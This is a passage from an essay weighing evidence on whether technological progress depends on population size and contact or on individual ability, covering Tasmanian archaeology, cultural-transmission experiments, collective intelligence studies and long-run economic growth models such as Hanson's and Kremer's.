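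A partial answer is that a tool can be simple to make but depend on harder skills for its usefulness. Someone who no longer knows how to sew a warm cloak has less use for a bone awl. This explanation assumes that the Tasmanians lost the ability to sew such cloaks, and the evidence for that is indirect. The two sides also disagree about boats. Vaesen and his co-authors say the Tasmanians had seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along as they swam.

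### Climate, diet and risk

Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians made sensible choices. One suggested that grease and ochre on the skin protected people from the weather better than clothing did. Another argued that fishing wasn't worth the effort because there were plenty of seals and seabirds to eat.

Henrich answers by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is about ten degrees further from the equator and has similar vegetation and the same incessant cold wind. Like the Tasmanians, the Fuegians lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they fished with nets and barbed spears, hunted with bows, and wore sewn capes and moccasins. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison is strong evidence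 against the idea that a cold coast made fishing and clothing pointless, but it can't separate the effect of numbers from that of contact, because the Fuegians had more of both.

According to the *risk hypothesis*, people make more elaborate tools where a failed hunt is more likely to mean starvation. A hunter with only a few weeks to catch enough for the winter needs reliable equipment. This explains why Arctic foragers tend to have the most complex tools. It explains Tasmania less well, because Tasmania is temperate, and foragers in temperate places generally had more complex tools than foragers in deserts or the tropics, yet the Tasmanians had much simpler ones.

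Henrich also cites the Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. They tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting technology of 23 foraging groups. But the Tiwi lived in the tropics, where the risk hypothesis predicts simple tools anyway. They also numbered about 5,500, slightly more than Henrich's estimate for Tasmania before its population fell. If 5,000 people were once enough to sustain a richer toolkit in Tasmania, the Tasmanians' contact with the mainland must have mattered more than their number.

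### Fishing tackle in Oceania

Single cases leave too much room for interpretation, so *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten societies in Oceania around the time of early European contact. Two earlier studies had found no effect of population, but both used groups on continents, for which nobody had data on contact between groups. Islands have clearer boundaries, and Kline and Boyd took contact between groups into account as well as population.

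Researchers counted the kinds of tools in each society and the number of working parts in each tool. In a newspaper column, the science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which has 16. Societies with more people had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had much more varied and complex tools than the small islands.

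With only ten societies, one or two unusual islands could make a large difference to the result. Read also analysed data from Oceania, in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), and rejected the link. But a larger study supports Kline and Boyd. Mark Collard, an archaeologist who later co-wrote the 2016 critique with Vaesen, studied 40 groups of farmers and herders with colleagues in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013). They reported that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of kinds of tool and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. The risk of food shortages explained no further variation.

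Neither study shows why larger populations had more tools. Vaesen and his co-authors point out that larger societies tend to have specialists, and that neither study accounted for this. A full-time boatbuilder can master techniques that someone who also has to farm and fish would never have time to learn. The correlation could therefore be evidence for division of labour as much as for accumulated knowledge.

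### Foragers and the dispute over counting people

Among hunter-gatherers, the link between population size and technology mostly disappears. *Risk, mobility or population size* (Collard, Buchanan and colleagues, 2013) found no effect of population among groups in western North America. Vaesen and colleagues collected eight studies that tested population against at least one rival explanation. The two on food producers, in Oceania and elsewhere, found that population mattered, and the other six didn't. Four of those six found that only environmental risk mattered.

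In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues dispute the tally. They say that several of the six studies reuse much the same data and that one doesn't test the question at all. They also think the studies were wrong to treat neighbouring communities as separate populations, because the theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge. Collard's data included nine groups of Shoshone, who married each other and held rituals together. Three other groups in his sample, the Yurok, Karok and Hupa, used the same shell money. If groups in such contact also shared knowledge, the theory doesn't predict that the larger ones would have more kinds of tools.

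The headcounts were also unreliable. Henrich and his co-authors compared the figures for 15 Californian groups in Collard's source with those in an older survey, and the figures matched for only one group. The North Foothills Yokuts numbered 360 in one source and 3,900 in the other. Errors this large could hide a real effect.

These are good reasons not to treat the forager studies as a refutation of the theory, but the studies don't support it either. If researchers measure contact only after finding no effect, they can explain away almost any failure. They need to decide who was learning from whom before they test for an effect. Languages may make such a test possible, because they separate communities more clearly than tools do and depend less on climate. In Polynesia, larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster.

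The other main dispute is about who people copy. Foragers often say they learned their skills from their parents, and if everyone learned only from a parent, a larger population would offer no advantage. Henrich and his colleagues reply that people start with their parents and then look for someone better. Among the Aka of central Africa, most people say they learned from a parent, but boys also learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. A study of women learning a weaving technique in Tonga estimated the α and β in Henrich's equation and found that losses were plausible if the teachers weren't skilled enough.

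*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) reports simulations in which population matters much less if complexity means how far a technology's parts depend on each other, rather than how hard the technology is to copy. Researchers don't yet have the evidence to say which definition is right.

Population growth is an equally uncertain explanation for gains in technology. In 2009 Adam Powell and colleagues argued that more complex tools and art appeared in different regions once there were enough people. Vaesen and his co-authors cite later genetic estimates suggesting that when these tools and art appeared, populations in Africa were shrinking and the population of Europe was at a historic low.

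In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), the critics Vaesen, Collard and colleagues narrowed their claim. They said they objected to archaeologists' use of population size to explain the past, but did not deny that it could ever matter. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) is more categorical, claiming that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools support the risk hypothesis, although even Vaesen and his colleagues mention studies that don't. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) simulated how contact between groups affects the link between population size and toolkits. It notes that population size may predict toolkits better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers, as the evidence currently suggests.

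### What these comparisons can't measure

The Polar Inuit knew what a kayak was but did not reinvent it in forty years, which shows that a small group of people cannot always use their intelligence to recover what they need. Evidence from farmers and fishers gives reasonable support to the broader claim that more people in contact produce better technology, but evidence from foragers gives much less.

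These comparisons assume that individual ability hardly varies, so they can't show that it is unimportant. If you plant the same variety of wheat in ten fields and water each one differently, you may find that water makes an enormous difference, but you won't learn whether another variety would have grown better. Similarly, the failure of the Polar Inuit, a small group with ordinary human abilities, doesn't show what an equally small group with much greater abilities could have done.

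After some ten thousand years of isolation, the few thousand Tasmanians still had baskets, boats, ochre mines and creation myths, a far richer culture than any group of apes has. Small numbers and isolation are therefore not enough to explain why apes' cultures are so simple.

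## Laboratory studies of groups and individuals

In a laboratory, researchers can decide how many others each participant learns from while keeping the task the same, whereas they can't randomly assign people to grow up on small or large islands. They can also test whether participants understand what they are making, which archaeologists can't do with the people who made bone tools. The drawback is that the technology tends to be simple, such as a paper plane, and a generation lasts a few minutes.

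### How a transmission chain works

In a *transmission chain*, one person attempts a task, the next sees the result before trying it, and so on. Researchers measure whether performance rises or falls along the chain. In some versions, a few people work side by side, and a newcomer regularly replaces whoever has been there longest.

Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, describe an early experiment, from 1961, that tested how long a false belief could survive. People in small groups took turns estimating the strength of an optical illusion of movement. Actors in the first groups exaggerated their estimates, and ordinary participants gradually replaced them. The exaggeration persisted for several generations of participants after the last actor left, then disappeared.

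Repeated copying may also remove some pointless habits. Young children who watch an adult open a puzzle box copy even the useless steps, but in a 2008 study that passed the technique along eight chains of five or six children, the useless steps soon dropped out of most chains. This may instead have happened because children are less willing to imitate another child than an adult.

In 2008 Caldwell and Millen applied the method to technology, running ten chains of ten people making paper planes and ten more building towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. Planes flew further and towers stood taller later in the chains. In a follow-up, planes improved even when participants saw only finished planes. Teaching seems to matter more for other tasks. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, notes that improvement is more likely when people can teach or talk to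 each other, as in some experiments on making hand-axes and baskets.

### Does a larger group do better?

In Henrich's equation, having four people to learn from instead of one helps as much as a population growing from 1,000 to 4,000, so even small experiments should show an effect.

Maxime Derex and colleagues published the best-known test in *Nature* in 2013. According to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*, 366 male students played a computer game over 15 rounds, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They first saw how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net, then tried to copy or improve on the designs. They could also see the other group members' scores and look at the method one of them had used. In larger groups, tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and the group was more likely to keep making both kinds of tool.

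Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse, which makes the original result less certain. Such disagreements can arise because groups can be scored in more than one way. A group of 16 is more likely than a pair to include one excellent player, so its best score may be higher even if its average player is no better.

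Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, ran two experiments in which participants could learn from either one or five members of the previous generation. In the first, participants learned to use image-editing software, and skill improved over ten generations only when they had five people to learn from. The second started with trained experts in tying knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when each learner had only one person to copy. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five people to learn from was better than everyone with one. The knot experiment is the closest laboratory parallel to what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania, because the skill declined even though nobody's ability changed.

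Caldwell and Millen's 2010 experiment with paper planes had a different result. It compared chains in which participants could watch one, two or three others, with ten chains of ten people for each group size, 300 people in all. Participants earned an extra ten pence for each metre their plane flew, and the average bonus of 60 pence implies a typical flight of about six metres. Planes improved along the chains when participants could watch one or two people, but there was no clear improvement when they could watch three. Late in the chains, planes even seemed to do worse with three people to watch than with two, though Caldwell and Millen warn that they made enough comparisons for this to be chance.

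In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with 543 students. Participants spent 90 seconds studying each plane from the previous generation and the distance it had flown, then had five minutes to build their own. For comparison, others worked alone and built eight planes in a row.

| What participants saw before building | Chains | Change in flight distance from first to eighth generation |
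|---|---|---|
| Their own last plane | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One other person's plane | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two other people's planes | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four other people's planes | 8 | −0.23 m |

The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from no change. The larger groups' planes varied more, and the best of their first-generation planes flew further, but the groups failed to use this advantage.

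Fay and colleagues suggest that four planes are too many to hold in mind. They asked raters how closely each new plane resembled the earlier ones and found that the resemblance was weaker in larger groups. But some of that difference comes from averaging. The raters compared 1,449 pairs of planes, which is exactly the number we get by pairing each new plane with every plane its maker had seen, so someone who copied one of four planes perfectly and ignored the rest would still get a low average. The failure to improve is well supported, but the evidence that overloaded memory caused it is weaker.

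### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in whether learners could ignore poor examples. Derex's players saw everyone's scores and chose one person to learn from. Participants in the image-editing and knot experiments also knew the scores and mostly learned from the best. Fay and colleagues made everyone study every plane, because they wanted to measure the effect of numbers alone.

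Henrich's equation assumes that learners pick out the most skilled person, so the paper-plane results don't refute it, but they do show how much depends on that assumption. In the simulations by Querbes and colleagues, too, large populations tended to keep their advantage with intricate technologies only if learners could reliably identify the best person to copy. A larger population may therefore need a way to identify its experts, such as prizes, reputations or open competition, before it gains much from having more of them.

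Time may explain part of Caldwell and Millen's result. In their largest groups, a newcomer replaced someone every 100 seconds, and the planes on display changed at the same rate. Fay and colleagues removed this problem by allowing the same time for every plane, and larger groups still failed to improve. But their participants saw the planes one after another and could not look at any while building.

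Whether seeing more demonstrators helps also depends on the task. Most adults can already fold a paper plane, and one decent example may be all they need. With a complicated knot, a learner who misses a step from one demonstrator may catch it from another. Other tasks let people combine contributions. In one experiment, 80 people in ten chains worked on jigsaw puzzles. Chains whose members saw three half-finished puzzles from the previous generation solved more pieces over successive generations, while chains whose members saw only one didn't. People can easily combine the finished corners of three jigsaws, but a plane made from halves of two good ones may not fly.

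Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, count five experiments in favour of an effect of group size and two against. They note that most of the designs match Henrich's original model only loosely, which weakens the evidence on both sides. They also describe an experiment in which people could improve a design or combine designs from different lines of development, an option Henrich's model doesn't include. Highly connected groups settled on similar solutions and innovated more slowly than groups with fewer connections.

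Henrich and Muthukrishna say that a large body of observational and experimental evidence supports the power of population size. The experiments better support the narrower claim that having more people to learn from helps when the skill is hard to copy or its parts are easy to combine, and when learners can tell who is good at it.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Besides group size, the two accounts disagree about whether technology can improve without anyone understanding why it works. Boyd and his colleagues claim that it can, and in 2019 Derex, Boyd and two others tested this with a wheel. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide towards or away from the hub, and participants tried to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don’t understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes the first part, which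 used 14 chains of five people. Each person tried a few arrangements, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

Two principles determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin, just as a skater spins faster with her arms pulled in. Moving one weight outwards can also unbalance the wheel so that it starts faster. To test whether participants understood this, the researchers showed them pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster.

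Wheels became faster along the chains, but participants' understanding didn't improve to match. This can happen because people who try several arrangements and pass on good ones raise the standard, even if they choose what to try at random.

In another set of chains, participants also wrote down their theory of the wheel for the next person, but this did not make the wheels improve faster. Most theories covered only one of the two principles, and people who inherited one of these theories explored fewer alternatives. They may have overlooked the other principle because the explanation they received was partly correct.

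François Osiurak and colleagues, who think that technical reasoning drives technological progress, repeated part of the experiment and reported in 2021 that understanding did rise as the wheels got faster. However, this doesn't show that understanding caused the improvement, because people later in a chain saw better wheels, which may be easier to learn from.

A 2016 experiment by Osiurak and other colleagues is better evidence, because it measured participants' reasoning about physical objects separately from the tools they made. This reasoning was a better predictor than social skills of how well chains of toolmakers did, and the learners' reasoning mattered much more than their teachers'. This suggests that learning from others partly involves working out what their tools do. A brain-imaging study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*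 (2025), supports this, since brain areas linked to technical reasoning were active while participants watched other people make tools.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* compares the original wheel experiment with Osiurak's version and a third from Gothenburg. All the participants had already learned some physics at school and could form ideas about how the wheel worked. Even if these ideas were too incomplete to pass the test of understanding, they may have guided participants towards sensible arrangements.

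Understanding could also matter more when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who knows only that a technique works will struggle to adapt it if the usual materials run out. If the tenth person in a chain received a wheel with five spokes, the inherited settings would no longer apply, but someone who knew that weights near the hub help would have a starting point for finding new ones. The original experiment never changed the wheel, so it couldn't measure this benefit.

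Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had already compared people with computer-controlled players that could learn but couldn't reason about what to try next. They found that reasoning made an important contribution to innovation, but also that people in groups produced more complex virtual objects than any person working alone for the same time. The finding about reasoning is notable because Boyd has done the most to argue that culture matters more than reasoning.

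### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Transmission chains test whether knowledge builds up over time. Other studies test how well a group works together in the moment, which is closer to division of labour and coordination.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *general intelligence*, or *g*. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for an equivalent in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, which they called *collective intelligence* or *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in performance. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* notes that the equivalent figure for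 individuals is usually 30% to 50%.

The surprising claim was that the average intelligence of a group's members predicted *c* only weakly, as did the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups did better when their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes, when they took turns in conversation, and when more of them were women.

In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested the claim in three studies with 312 people and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and that neither turn-taking nor the number of women helped.

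Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues then combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, far more data than Bates and Gupta had. Their 2021 analysis again found a collective intelligence factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did. But *High-performing teams*, a 2024 study, again found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, skill at reading emotions or the share of women.

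It is also unclear whether *c* predicts anything beyond the tests that define it. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on other tasks, or about 7% of the variation. Only five of the samples, totalling 366 groups, took account of members' own intelligence. *High-performing teams* cites a correlation of 0.31 between the average intelligence of a group's members and the group's performance. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so we can't conclude that *c* is the worse predictor, but it isn't clearly better.

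The research teams may disagree partly because of who took part in their studies. If all the groups consist of equally able students, ability can't explain why some groups do better, so the differences will seem to come entirely from manners and teamwork. Ability will seem more important if members vary widely in it. A finding that individual skill matters little among university students would therefore be very weak evidence about individuals who differ as much as humans and chimpanzees do. The groups also didn't last long enough to pass anything on, so even a perfectly reliable *c* would be evidence about organisation, not accumulated knowledge.

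### From minutes to millennia

The wheel experiment shows that a technology can improve while its makers' understanding lags behind, and the knot experiment shows that a skill can decline among people whose ability is unchanged. The experiments don't show how often either happened in prehistory.

The participants also bring a lot of culture with them. Even the people who built eight planes alone had seen paper planes before, could read the instructions and had spent years at school. They improved as much as the chains in which each person saw one earlier plane, but this doesn't show how well individuals learn without culture. Fay and colleagues also warn against comparing the two conditions directly, since the people working alone got eight attempts and everyone else got one.

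Many of these tasks can't show cumulative culture in the strict sense, because a clever participant can often solve the whole problem in an afternoon. A student can work out how to make a good paper plane in an hour, but not how to hunt seals through the ice. Short experiments can therefore make inherited knowledge look less necessary than it is.

Laboratories make social learning easier in other ways. Researchers usually give participants accurate scores, so everyone knows which design is best. Outside the laboratory this is harder to judge, because a hunter who brings home more meat may have a better bow or may just be more skilled or luckier. Strangers in an experiment also have little reason to hide a good technique, whereas a craftsman may guard one from his rivals. But participants get only a few minutes with each demonstrator, far less than the years an apprentice may have.

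Another problem is that the largest groups in these experiments had only 16 members. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* points out that in a dense population the number of similar options can grow by orders of magnitude, until people can no longer keep up with them or tell which are best. The trouble Fay's participants had with four planes might therefore be worse in a city, unless people have found ways to sort good ideas from bad.

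Small effects can also add up over periods too long for any experiment to cover. Bone tools disappeared from Tasmania over about 4,500 years, or roughly 180 generations of 25 years. If a skill declined by 1% per generation, an experiment with eight generations of paper planes would probably be too short to detect the decline, but after 180 generations about 84% of the skill would be gone.

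## Long-run economic growth: more minds or better minds

The largest groups in the laboratory had 16 members, but the human population has grown to billions. If more minds produce faster progress, we should see it in economic history. Some economists describe that history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them, and others as one continuous acceleration.

### Hanson's growth modes

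*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted curves to estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over the last two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early estimates are based on population, assuming most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson found that three modes of growth, each with its own constant doubling time, describe the estimates well. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains in the fossil record.

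| What grew | Doubling time | When the mode took over | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million years ago | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson's model lets an old and a new mode overlap. Farming replaced foraging quickly because both needed the same land and labour. Industry took over much more slowly because it and farming supported each other. Better farms freed people to work in factories, and factories made better farm tools. Industrial growth was therefore visible centuries before industry's contribution overtook farming's.

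If the next growth mode brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought such a change was likely within a century. He calculated that within six years of becoming noticeable, it would multiply the economy by more than all the growth of the previous two million years had.

This forecast depends on just three speed-ups, one of which compares output with brain size, and on how the modes combine. Hanson also tried a simpler model that adds four exponential curves, in which the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. When he fitted both models to data from before 1900, the simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century and his preferred one predicted 22-fold, compared with actual growth of 37-fold.

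The preferred model has also predicted later growth poorly. When two modes contribute equally, the growth rate is the average of their rates, so output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) reports that the latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

### Why innovations might have spread faster

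Brains didn't change noticeably when farming or industry began, so Hanson looked for another cause. He reasoned that a new mode of growth should already exist on a small scale inside the old economy, growing at its faster rate. Scientific journals fit this description, doubling in number about every 15 years from 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10.

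Hanson credits networks of specialists with the rise of industry. These specialists could pass on knowledge in writing to others in their field, whereas innovations in the farming era had mostly spread from place to place as seeds and tools. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he also says that our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but that no group gained a comparable lead from farming or industry. He attributes this difference mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors.

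Hanson calls the evidence from journals weak, and he is right. Many things were growing in the eighteenth century, so it isn't hard to find one that doubled every 10 to 20 years. He has no similar series for farming. His table gives some support to Yudkowsky, since Hanson says that economic growth could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. On this account, better brains made the first speed-up possible, and better ways of spreading ideas explain the later ones.

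### Kremer's model of people and ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains long-run growth without separate modes. Kremer assumes that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population. Everyone can use each invention, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas for all to share. He also assumes that, for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people, because populations grew until food ran short again.

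Let *p* be the population and *g* the research productivity of each person, so that technology improves at the rate *g* × *p*. Let α be the exponent that measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. (It has nothing to do with the α in Henrich's equation.) Then:

growth rate of population = *g* × *p* ÷ (1 − α)

If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people, because the additional people also produce food.

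In Kremer's model, the percentage growth rate rises with the population, rather than staying the same as in exponential growth, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If 4 million people take 4,000 years to become 8 million, the next doubling takes 2,000 years and the one after that 1,000. The population would become infinite after 8,000 years, by the same arithmetic as Solomonoff's explosion of speed.

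Kremer's figures show a large acceleration in world population growth. The population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600. By the 1960s it was growing by 2% a year. Across the whole period, each additional billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about half a percentage point higher.

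This process could not continue indefinitely. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow soon after they published. Kremer argues that people eventually became rich enough to want fewer children, so new ideas no longer led to more people.

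Kremer's prediction about population applies only to places that can't learn from each other, because ideas cross borders. He uses this to explain why the countries with the most people haven't been the most inventive or the richest. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but Belgians can use inventions from everywhere, and they have the education and institutions to do so. Kremer also allows for poverty to make people less inventive.

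### Regions cut off by rising seas

After the last ice age, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World (Africa, Asia and Europe), the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If all four began with similar technology and about the same number of people per square kilometre, the larger regions had more people, and their technology should have progressed faster. Kremer compared the four regions around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage. He used the Old World's population density to set the model's research productivity, then used the model to predict the other regions' densities.

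| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | Used to set the model |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia and finally Tasmania. If land area made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. Kremer adds a fifth case, Flinders Island near Tasmania, where the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it.

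The model predicts the actual numbers less well. It predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' population density. It also requires research productivity to be about six times as high as Kremer's world population figures suggest, although part of this gap arises because those figures treat the whole world as sharing ideas. The simple version can't explain why Tasmanians lost tools, because it doesn't allow for people forgetting anything.

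Larger regions also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate, and a greater variety of climates. With only four or five regions to compare, nobody can separate these advantages from the effect of population. But the comparison makes it harder to believe that technology advances at the same speed regardless of population.

### Can anyone know how many people lived in 5000 BC?

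The regional comparison depends mostly on what explorers and archaeologists found, while the curves depend on estimates of ancient populations. Garfinkel (2020) tried to trace these estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Other series provide little independent confirmation. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same 1978 population atlas as Kremer. Brad De Long, who compiled the output series that Hanson adapted, found that most long-run population estimates agree closely, but warned that this does not make them correct.

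A modest error in the population estimates could explain much of the apparent acceleration in ancient population growth. Kremer's figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The population therefore grew 2.5-fold in the last 1,500 years. At that rate, it would have grown 450-fold in the previous 10,000 years, but Kremer's figures show only about 43-fold growth, so growth seems to have sped up. If the true figure for the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth would have been slower after that date than before it.

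Kremer had argued that random errors in the data should count against his theory. If he underestimates the population at some date, later growth looks too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly. He added that the atlas's compilers seem to have thought of population as rising in steps, which would also count against the theory. These are reasonable replies to the charge of bias, but they don't make the figures more informative.

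Garfinkel found that the data up to 1700 couldn't rule out ordinary exponential growth. He thinks it at least as plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change. For example, he describes the historian Robert Allen's view that expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and that cheap coal was available to power them. He also thinks that Kremer exaggerates the role of new ideas in earlier growth, much of which came from clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals.

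In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to use. But he argued that this removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. Growth since 1500 has sped up gradually, which doesn't look like a sudden change from one constant rate to another. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries could look gradual too.

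Roodman replies that Garfinkel should have tested whether the growth rate rises with the size of the economy at all, not whether it rises in exact proportion. He estimates that over the last 12,000 years, each doubling of world output raised its growth rate by about 46%. That is still enough for output to become infinite in his model, with a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't take the date literally, since infinite output is physically impossible, but he sees it as a sign that growth may be less stable than it looks. He also accepts that acceleration may come in episodes, because output in 1820 was surprisingly high even by his model.

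Holden Karnofsky, who has used the idea of long-run acceleration in his writing about AI, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit for it in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems fair for the last few centuries but generous for the ancient past. Neither side's view of the data rules out another acceleration, since Hanson also expected one, based on his model of separate growth modes. The dispute matters more for explaining what caused past acceleration. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, the growth record gives little reason to think that population drove it.

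### Ideas are getting harder to find

Records from the last century are much better and include the number of researchers, so economists can calculate research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Bloom and colleagues did this for several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that research productivity had fallen sharply.

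Computer chips are a well-known example of research becoming less productive. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up this pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers. Each researcher therefore contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

The fall could reflect the rising difficulty of ideas (β), the duplication penalty (λ) or both. Firms may also have hired the ablest people first, so that the average researcher became less able. In each case, more minds kept progress going, but with steeply falling returns.

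This seems to contradict Kremer's model, in which research productivity per person stays constant. But Kremer also tried a version, based on a proposal by the economist Charles Jones, in which existing technology can make new ideas harder to find. If β is 1 and α is two-thirds, doubling the population raises its growth rate by 59% instead of 100%. Growth still accelerates, as it would for any β below 3. Roodman likewise argues that growth can accelerate despite falling returns to research, provided that people and capital increase along with technology. However, Garfinkel warns that the model may no longer predict acceleration if we estimate its parameters from recent data.

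Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, question whether productivity grows exponentially even in modern economies, finding that it rises by a roughly constant amount, not a constant percentage. Productivity that rose from 100 to 102 would next reach 104 and then 106, so its percentage growth would slowly decline. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, had found that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This pattern looks more like a series of steps than Kremer's smooth curve, but it doesn't match Hanson's single industrial mode either.

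### What history can say about better minds

In his equation, Kremer assumes that doubling everyone's research productivity has the same effect as doubling the population. This leaves out the possibility that a much better mind could have ideas that no number of ordinary people would have.

Studies of inventors show that ability matters within the normal human range. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Bell and colleagues linked patents to tax records and, for some inventors, to childhood test scores. Children who did well in maths were much more likely to become inventors. But children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half, and large gaps by family income remained among children with similar scores. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), by Aghion and colleagues, compared Finnish patents with IQ tests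 and also found that people with higher scores were more likely to invent, even after allowing for their parents' income.

These studies show who invents, but they don't measure how much progress would slow without those people. If an able engineer patents a device a month before a rival would have, her ability explains why she holds the patent, but it brought the device forward by only a month. Henrich and Muthukrishna emphasise how often inventions are made simultaneously, which suggests that such cases are common. But counting patents could understate the importance of ability if a few exceptional people make discoveries that matter far more than the rest.

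The evidence from the whole of economic history is much thinner. The population has grown about 2,000-fold since 10,000 BC, while average inborn ability has probably changed very little. The record can therefore show the effect of having many more people of roughly the same ability, but it includes no period when people became far more able. The long wait before farming shows that human-level ability wasn't enough for rapid growth, but it doesn't show how much a higher level would have achieved.

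Yudkowsky similarly objected that Hanson was extrapolating from a graph of what people produced while their brains stayed the same, which can't be used to predict what would happen if brains changed. He guessed that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, might shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years. He expected an AI that could redesign itself to move much faster than even a one-month doubling time would suggest, so he thought it made no sense to forecast the same growth rate for the drugs and the AI.

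Hanson replied that his estimate was for the next big change, whatever it turned out to be. That is a sensible way to forecast when you don't know what is coming. But if the next change is an improvement in minds, farming and industry are poor precedents. The closest precedent in Hanson's table is the growth of animal brains, which took hundreds of millions of years because it happened through natural selection.

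## Whether the human case applies to machines

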